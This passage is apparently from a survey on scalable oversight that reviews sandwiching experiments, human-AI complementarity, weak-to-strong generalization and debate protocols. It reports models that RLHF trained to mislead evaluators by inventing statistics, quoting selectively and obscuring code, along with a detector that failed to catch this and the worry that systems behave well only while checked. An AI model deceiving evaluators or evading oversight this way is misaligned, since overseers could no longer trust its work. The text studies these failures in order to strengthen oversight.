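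Help from an AI system affects people differently depending on whether it includes a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI system that could search the web judged the same 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes among people.

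On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI system scored 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI system's for the rest gave 89.3%. This reverses the roles in the strategy from the exam questions, because here the AI system answers when it is confident and defers to people otherwise. The combination scored higher than either did alone, even though neither had checked the other's work.

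Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI system was unsure. The table shows how accurate individual people were with three of them.

| Help | AI system's verdict right | AI system's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI system's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
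| Two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Quotations alone helped when the model's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The opposing arguments may have had no effect because that version had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

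When people who had seen the quotations judged the uncertain sentences, the combined accuracy of people and the AI system rose to 91.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. In a later round, when people had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, quotations no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. An assistant tested on beginners may therefore be useless or harmful to the same people a few months later.

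Offering several answers instead of one does not seem to solve the problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

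*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer difference. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as detecting lies by AI systems and recognising unsafe plans. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order. The table shows the accuracy of majority votes.

| | All questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
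|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On two of the test sets, when the right answer was among the candidates but the model preferred another, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They could not see which candidate the model preferred, so they must have found the wrong ones more convincing themselves.

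These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. The model that suggested answers also had no web search, whereas the researchers let Sonnet search the web on two of the eight test sets when measuring its own accuracy.

### When the AI system is better than the person

In studies that compare people, AI systems and combinations of the two, a combination seldom beats an AI system that is better than the person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in performance in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks.

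| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination and person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination and the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI system was better | −0.54 |

Researchers who only compared people using an AI system with people working alone would conclude that the system was a great help, even though it would usually have done better without the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI system. In one set of experiments they describe, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy and an AI system with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was again 73% accurate but people were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%.

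A sandwiching experiment always puts people in the weaker position, so people working with the model should be expected to do worse, on average, than the model alone. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits this pattern, but the one by Bowman and colleagues does not. Most of the AI systems in the analysis were less capable than current language models. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of cases, so the result may not apply to protocols that divide the work differently.

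Feedback may partly explain the exception, since Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback like this. When the AI system explained its advice, human–AI combinations with feedback did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (+0.30), though this could be due to chance. Those without feedback did clearly worse (−0.31). People may need to see when explanations lead to wrong answers to learn which ones to distrust.

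No study in the analysis varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Bowman and colleagues' own data also show little learning, since participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the task. But an experiment that gives feedback could make oversight look easier than it would be for supervisors who never find out whether they were right.

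### Baselines that detect deference

Every oversight experiment should report how accurate evaluators would have been if they had always copied the model. This takes almost no extra work, because researchers only have to score the model's own answers. They should use the same questions the evaluators see, and prompt the model with the best method known, so that the baseline isn't artificially low.

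Consultancy in its original form can't provide a deference baseline, because someone who always agrees with the consultant scores 50% no matter how much the model knows. Beating the consultancy baseline in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, does not show that a protocol beats deference. Open consultancy is a harder test, and when Recchia and colleagues published their results, they knew of no experiment in which a protocol had beaten it with human evaluators and a leading model.

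Evaluators using a protocol may beat simple copying of the model's answers only because they combine their own knowledge with the model's. Researchers can test for this with a second baseline. Evaluators first answer every question and state their confidence, before they see anything from the model. The researchers then keep the answers above a confidence cut-off and replace the rest with the model's. They should choose the cut-off using separate questions. If evaluators using the protocol score no higher than these combined answers, the experiment provides no evidence that checking the model improved their accuracy.

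### Scoring the model's mistakes separately

Deference and oversight look most different on the questions the model gets wrong. Someone who always copies the model is right on none of them. Shi and colleagues therefore calculate evaluators' accuracy separately for the questions on which the model is right and wrong. The two figures combine as follows:

overall accuracy = model's accuracy × evaluators' accuracy where it is right + model's error rate × evaluators' accuracy where it is wrong

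Evaluators do better than they would by deferring to the model only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was correct and 38% of the time when it was wrong. The model was right on 75% of questions, so participants corrected 0.25 × 38% = 9.5% of all answers and spoiled 0.75 × 18% = 13.5%, which is why they scored four points below the model.

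Protocols can differ in ways that show up only in these separate scores. A protocol that corrects 30% of the model's errors and spoils 10% of its right answers has the same overall accuracy with this model as deference. Yet it provides some oversight, and researchers might be able to improve it. A high score on the model's mistakes isn't enough, however, because on two-option questions, someone who rejected every answer would correct all of the model's mistakes.

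### How often the model should be wrong

Researchers can change an experiment's result by changing the share of questions the model gets wrong. The table uses the same evaluators, who are right 82% of the time when the model is right and 38% of the time when it is wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Evaluators | Always copying the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 75% | 71% | 75% | −4 |
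| 95% | 80% | 95% | −15 |

These evaluators appear to provide useful oversight when the model is right half the time, but to do serious damage when it is right 95% of the time. They neither help nor hurt when it is right 68% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the model was wrong.

In reality, evaluators would also behave differently in the three rows. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labellers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one study where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining their judgments raised the miss rate. People who check a model that is nearly always right may similarly stop noticing its mistakes, and adding people won't necessarily help.

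An even split between correct and incorrect model answers is best for finding out whether a protocol helps people recognise errors. It gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, and evaluators gain nothing by deferring to the model. But it also removes the main reason people defer, because they have no grounds for trusting a model that is wrong half the time. A protocol that works under these conditions could fail with a model that evaluators have learned to trust. Recchia and colleagues point out that this trust can influence people even when they haven't seen the model's answer, because they may guess what it would be. They suggest that some experiments should show evaluators the model's usual answer before the protocol begins.

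Testing with a realistic error rate requires many more judgments. To collect 350 judgments of wrong answers, researchers need 700 in total if half of the answers are wrong, but 7,000 if 5% are. They could compare several protocols using an even split, then test only the best one with rare errors. In that second test, the evaluators should know no more about the error rate than a real supervisor would, and should not see the correct answers until the experiment is over.

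## Whether results carry over to superhuman systems

Sandwiching experiments assume that a novice supervising a current model is in a similar position to an expert supervising a superhuman system, one that is better at a task than any person. If a protocol lets people without medical training supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do, researchers hope it will also let doctors supervise a system that knows more medicine than any doctor. They can test whether the protocol works for the untrained people, but usually not whether it works for the doctors, because nobody could tell if the doctors had succeeded.

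The inference holds only if four things are true:

- The domains and evaluators in the experiments are representative of those that will matter later.
- Experts lack the same kinds of knowledge compared with a superhuman system as novices lack compared with a current model.
- The mistakes of a superhuman system are no harder to notice than those of the models in the experiments.
- The system doesn't behave differently once nobody is left who could catch it.

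### Domains and evaluators as samples

*Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers* (Hermann, Hu and Mozer) distinguishes fixed factors from random ones. With a fixed factor, such as the dose of a drug, the experimenter is interested in the particular values tested. With a random factor, such as the patients in a trial, the values come from a larger set, and the experimenter wants conclusions that also hold for patients outside the trial. In a sandwiching experiment, the protocol is a fixed factor and the evaluators are a random one. Researchers often analyse the domain as if it were fixed, even though they want conclusions about domains they have not tested.

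The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973. Language researchers tested a few dozen words on a sample of people, allowed for differences between the people but not between the words, and drew conclusions about the whole language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Tal Yarkoni has since argued that psychologists make the same mistake with tasks, materials and other features of their experiments. A study that tests thousands of participants on one task can provide strong evidence about that task but little about others.

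Suppose a protocol raises evaluators' accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and this benefit varies between domains with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of domains. The ranges in the table multiply the standard error by 3.18 for four domains and 2.13 for 16, instead of the usual 2, because a standard deviation estimated from a few domains is uncertain.

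| Domains tested | Standard error | 95% range for the average benefit | 95% range for the next domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 / √4 = 6 | −9 to +29 | −33 to +53 |
| 16 | 12 / √16 = 3 | +4 to +16 | −16 to +36 |

With four domains, researchers can't tell whether the protocol helps on average. Asking more questions in the same four domains wouldn't change this, because the uncertainty comes from differences between domains. With 16, the average benefit is clearly positive, but the protocol could still make evaluators less accurate in the next domain. If the benefits are normally distributed across domains, a protocol with these figures does so in about one domain in five, however precisely researchers know the average.

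Most oversight experiments are smaller than this. Bowman and colleagues used two test sets. With two domains, the standard error in this example is 8.5 and the multiplier is 12.7, so the range extends 108 points either side of the average, wider than the whole accuracy scale. Anyone who expects the result to hold in other domains is relying on an argument about why the protocol works, not on the statistics. Carro and colleagues had 324 people judge their debates, but on only ten topics, which the researchers chose for certain shared features.

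The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Workers recruited from one crowdwork site are a sample of that site's workers, so testing another thousand of them gives no information about how surgeons would respond.

Even a sample of 100 domains would exclude the ones scalable oversight is meant for, because researchers can only score an experiment in a domain with reference answers, where somebody or something can already check the model's work. Researchers could rank the available domains by how far the model exceeds its evaluators and see whether the benefit shrinks as the gap grows. But applying that trend to superhuman systems is extrapolation, and Engels and colleagues found that the trend differs greatly from one oversight game to another.

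### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a weak language model and trained a much stronger model on the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. They identified two ways their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman system.

A model trained on a supervisor's answers can learn to do the task, or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the model is capable of 95%. The model scores 95% and recovers the whole gap if it learns the task, but scores 70% and recovers none of it if it learns to predict the supervisor, even though predicting the supervisor fits the training data better.

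The strong models avoided some of their supervisors' mistakes but must have copied others, because they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging if it also holds for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suspect that it may not. Their strong models had not learned to predict small language models, whereas future systems will have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A human supervisor's mistakes may therefore be much easier to imitate than a weak model's.

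Training for too long also made imitation worse. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective, and that the strong model should avoid excessive training on the supervisor's answers. However, Burns and colleagues could identify the best moment only because they had the correct answers, whereas developers of a superhuman system would have to guess when to stop.

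The other difference is that human knowledge is already in the training data. A model that answers a school science question was probably trained on similar questions with good answers, so a weak supervisor only has to bring out an ability that people demonstrated in that data. Nobody has written superhuman answers to train on. If a system acquires superhuman abilities by trial and error, they may be harder to bring out.

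Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The stronger model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so a weak supervisor can bring out some abilities that a model never saw demonstrated. But people can easily recognise the categories used in this test, and the result may not apply to distinctions that no person can make.

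Sandwiching experiments with human evaluators also benefit from existing human knowledge. A model that argues about contract law was trained on explanations that lawyers wrote for students, and it can quote a textbook that the evaluator can look up. A system with a new theory of contract law would have to write the first explanation of it, and the evaluator would have no independent source to check that explanation against.

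The results also varied by domain, as the table shows for plain training on the weak model's answers.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the strong model grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

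A wider gap seemed to help in the language tests but hurt in the chess puzzles, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. The worst results came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train their models.

On the language tests, Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. When the supervisor was weakest relative to the model, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method lets the model overrule its supervisor, so it depends on the model's confident answers being right. People supervising a superhuman system would need another way to check whether those answers are right. Burns and colleagues suggest testing how much the differences between their experiments and the superhuman case matter by having eight-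 or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, which would at least replace a weak model's mistakes with human ones.

### When training rewards approval

In most sandwiching experiments, evaluators judge a model that has not been trained on their verdicts. But developers want to train models on these verdicts, and that training changes which mistakes a model makes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the change by having people judge answers from the same model before and after it was trained on human approval.

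For questions about long stories from QuALITY, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the story, the model's answer and its argument. The researchers trained the model with two reward signals, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about these stories and one that imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

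The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the students themselves.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
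| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often afterward. In the first column, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time once the model had been trained. The student evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

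The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. For the stories, they invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and argued more consistently for the wrong option, where the original model had sometimes contradicted itself halfway through. Such contradictions had exposed the model in most of the successful cases in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

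A further check supports the view that the flawed reward caused this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues used small models that are now very old, and their evaluators worked under time pressure without a protocol such as debate to help them. They also did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the results don't show whether experts would have resisted better. But stronger models should be better at finding arguments that persuade people, and the effect appeared in both domains without anyone intending it.

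Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had trained to write such programs, but little better than guessing on the model trained on approval. Evaluators in experiments where researchers tell a debater to lie may be equally unprepared for a model that became misleading because misleading answers earned approval.

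### Mistakes unlike human ones

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives several reasons why people may miss mistakes in research by AI systems, even when the systems aren't trying to sabotage it. One is that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes people are least likely to catch, an effect that Wen and colleagues measured.

This can happen even if the model learns no new way to mislead. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. Evaluators accept all 700 correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones, and reject the other 210. Training on their verdicts then corrects 189 of the 210 mistakes they rejected and none of the 90 they accepted.

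| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that evaluators reject | 210 | 21 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accept | 90 | 90 |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 210 / 300 = 70% | 21 / 111 = 19% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 90 / 790 = 11% | 90 / 979 = 9% |

Training has cut the model's error rate from 30% to 11%, but an approved answer is almost as likely to be wrong as before, because the evaluators now catch fewer than one mistake in five. A sandwiching experiment on the untrained model would have found that they catch 70% of mistakes. To measure the rate that matters, researchers have to train the model on the evaluators' verdicts first and then test the same kind of evaluators on its new answers.

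AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. In the paper's example, an AI doing research writes a test of whether another model is scheming, then gives the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never look at the file name. Experts' experience helps less here than with human work, because it has taught them where people go wrong. Planted errors are a poor test of this problem, since the people who plant or approve them tend to choose mistakes they can imagine.

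A third difficulty is that a correct solution may depend on arguments people can't follow, perhaps because it uses concepts no human has. Mathematicians reviewing AI proofs can leave the logic to a proof checker and focus on the definitions, but no such program exists for an argument that a system is safe.

Safety arguments also combine many pieces of evidence, whereas sandwiching experiments score each question separately. Suppose ten research papers by AI systems each double the odds that a new system is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would make them 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the probability that the system is safe is only about

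0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

An evaluator could judge each paper correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion. Scores on separate exam questions would not reveal this weakness.

Even so, the same paper recommends experiments that closely resemble sandwiching. It proposes research tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, including tasks whose evidence is correlated in complicated ways. It also suggests using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that the results are available to the experimenters but not to the model. Later results can reveal mistakes that experts missed during the project, so these projects match the superhuman case more closely than an exam whose answers an expert wrote.

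### Clients, lawyers and other objections

Soon after Cotra proposed sandwiching, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people already face this problem and have not solved it well. Business owners know what they want from a contract but need a lawyer who knows the law and doesn't know what they want. People have hired lawyers for centuries, yet someone who knew both would still usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. Wentworth saw the same difficulty between product designers and engineers, and between mortgage sellers and their customers, even when the seller means well. He gave an 80% probability that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem across domains without major conceptual progress, and he expected many impressive-looking successes to avoid the hard part.

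Cotra agreed that results can look good to people without being good. But she thought that too few people had worked on the problem to say whether it was fairly easy or very hard, and that trying to solve it could lead to the conceptual progress Wentworth wanted.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the two situations differ. A business owner who studied the relevant law for a year might write as good a contract as the expert. That is too much work for one contract, but a large team of AI systems might do that much thinking for the owner. Wentworth replied that many people who each think briefly about a small part of a problem are not equivalent to one person who thinks about it for a long time.

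The lawyer example is good evidence that ordinary conversation doesn't close the gap, even with an honest expert. It is weaker evidence against protocols such as debate, because a client can't make two copies of the same lawyer argue against each other, restart the conversation 20 times or inspect the lawyer's brain. But clients have protections that an evaluator of an AI system may lack. Lawyers have reputations to lose, clients can sue them, and another lawyer can review the contract. Researchers could also test Wentworth's objection directly by comparing the contracts that non-lawyers get using a protocol with those that legally trained business owners write.

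Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky saw some value in the basic test. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then check the result with people who are harder to fool. But the test works only while the system can't fool the second group and doesn't anticipate that they will check its answers. He wanted researchers to state conditions like these explicitly before claiming that a method would carry over:

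- The system could not model human psychology in detail.
- Training put only a small amount of pressure on the system to get approval.
- The situations in which researchers tested the system resembled those in which they trained it.

All three are likely to fail for a superhuman system. The study by Wen and colleagues shows what can happen when only the second fails.

Yudkowsky preferred research into what a model is thinking. GPT-3 clearly contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it, and he expected disaster if people understood superhuman systems no better. Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work, and that sandwiching has the advantage of making progress easy to recognise. She added a note supporting research on models' thinking but was unsure what it would involve in practice.

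Hubinger worried that getting a model to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment. He preferred that researchers work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that if they aimed at honesty in general, they would probably spend their time correcting falsehoods anyone could notice. Hubinger found this persuasive but still thought there might be a better way to describe the goal.

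Neither reply answers the objection about a system that behaves well because it expects someone to check. In a sandwiching experiment somebody always can check, so the experiment never shows how the system would behave when nobody can. Hubinger thought that if a model is already trying to trick the people who inspect it, they have lost, and that the aim should be to use inspections during training to prevent such models from arising. If he is right, a successful protocol still needs separate evidence that the system isn't deceiving its developers in this way.

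### Comparing protocols instead of trusting their scores

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ideally wanted experiments to establish with 90% confidence that a particular form of debate leads to the truth, but they feared that such a finding from simple tasks might not hold for advanced AI systems. They were more hopeful about comparisons, because a form of debate that is reliably better than another in today's experiments may still be better later, even if both have become less accurate. Developers would then at least know which one to use.

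Comparisons are statistically preferable because a hard domain tends to lower the results of every protocol, so comparing two protocols in the same domains removes much of the variation. Hermann and colleagues illustrate this with five accuracy scores for each of two models, averaging 51 and 41. Analyzing the scores as separate groups shows no clear difference (p = 0.53), but pairing the scores from the same test conditions shows a clear one (p = 0.003).

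In the earlier example, the benefit of a protocol varied between domains with a standard deviation of 12 points. Suppose two protocols both vary this much and their benefits have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

√(12² + 12² − 2 × 0.8 × 12 × 12) = 7.6

With four domains, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, compared with 6 for either protocol alone. This advantage disappears if the correlation is 0.5 or lower, which could happen if the protocols work in very different ways. Two versions of debate are therefore easier to compare than debate and a protocol in which the advisers cooperate.

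Some comparisons between protocols have already failed to carry over, however. Debate beat consultancy by ten points when skilled people argued about stories hidden from the evaluator, but lost by two when GPT-4 argued instead. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, which protocol is better depends on the evaluator's ability. A superhuman system would change the debaters more than any experiment has. Researchers can have more confidence in a ranking that stays the same over several generations of models.

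A ranking also doesn't show whether the better protocol is good enough. If one protocol lets through 40% of dangerous plans and another lets through 20%, developers should choose the second but shouldn't trust it with a power station. Irving and Askell suggest that people could decline to use AI systems for questions they can't judge reliably, because doing nothing is usually safer than acting on a bad answer. People need absolute results to decide when to decline.

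Irving and Askell also consider failures easier to believe than successes. They expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable, so a protocol that fails with simple tasks and weak systems will probably fail later too. This inference is reasonable when the evaluators cause the failure, because, as they put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." It is less convincing when the models cause it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate did not help when the critic was no better than the evaluator at judging solutions, but it could help with a stronger critic. Researchers who report a failure should therefore try to find out whether the evaluators or the models caused it.

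### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a direct case of top experts facing a superhuman system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games.

The researchers began by searching AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts. Most such patterns are useless, so they kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. For each remaining concept, they collected positions in which it mattered, together with AlphaZero's moves.

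Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, although they did not always find AlphaZero's move.

This is some of the best evidence that experts can learn concepts from a system that surpasses them. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without verbal explanations, and an adviser that could answer questions might have taught them more. But there were only four of them, and if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice with this kind of puzzle may also have helped. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, compares the search for meaningful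 new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. Because the researchers selected teachable concepts, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

The study also did not measure oversight, because the researchers scored the grandmasters by whether they chose AlphaZero's move. A player who could predict AlphaZero perfectly would have got full marks. An evaluator has to notice when a stronger system is wrong or dishonest. Agreeing with the system more often is no evidence of that ability, and AlphaZero had no reason to mislead anyone. Learning the system's concepts could still help, since a grandmaster who understands why AlphaZero gives up a pawn is better placed to recognise a bad imitation of the idea.

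Other chess research suggests that some of what these systems have learned may be hard to express in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that the researchers' method can't detect. They may instead use concepts that people don't have, and only that would be a problem for teaching people.

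Researchers could use chess to test the analogy behind sandwiching. Club players rated 1,800 would choose between two moves after a debate between advisers rated 2,400, and grandmasters rated 2,600 would do the same with advisers rated 3,200. Both gaps are 600 points, but only the grandmasters would have advisers stronger than any human. A still stronger engine would supply the correct answers. Before running the grandmaster experiment, the researchers would use results from club players at several levels to predict how much debate should help the grandmasters.

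If the prediction failed, there would be little reason to trust the analogy in medicine or law, where nobody can run the second experiment. If it succeeded, the analogy would have held in one test, in a domain with fixed rules and with advisers that had not been trained on the grandmasters' approval. The researchers could then train the advisers on that approval and repeat the experiment.
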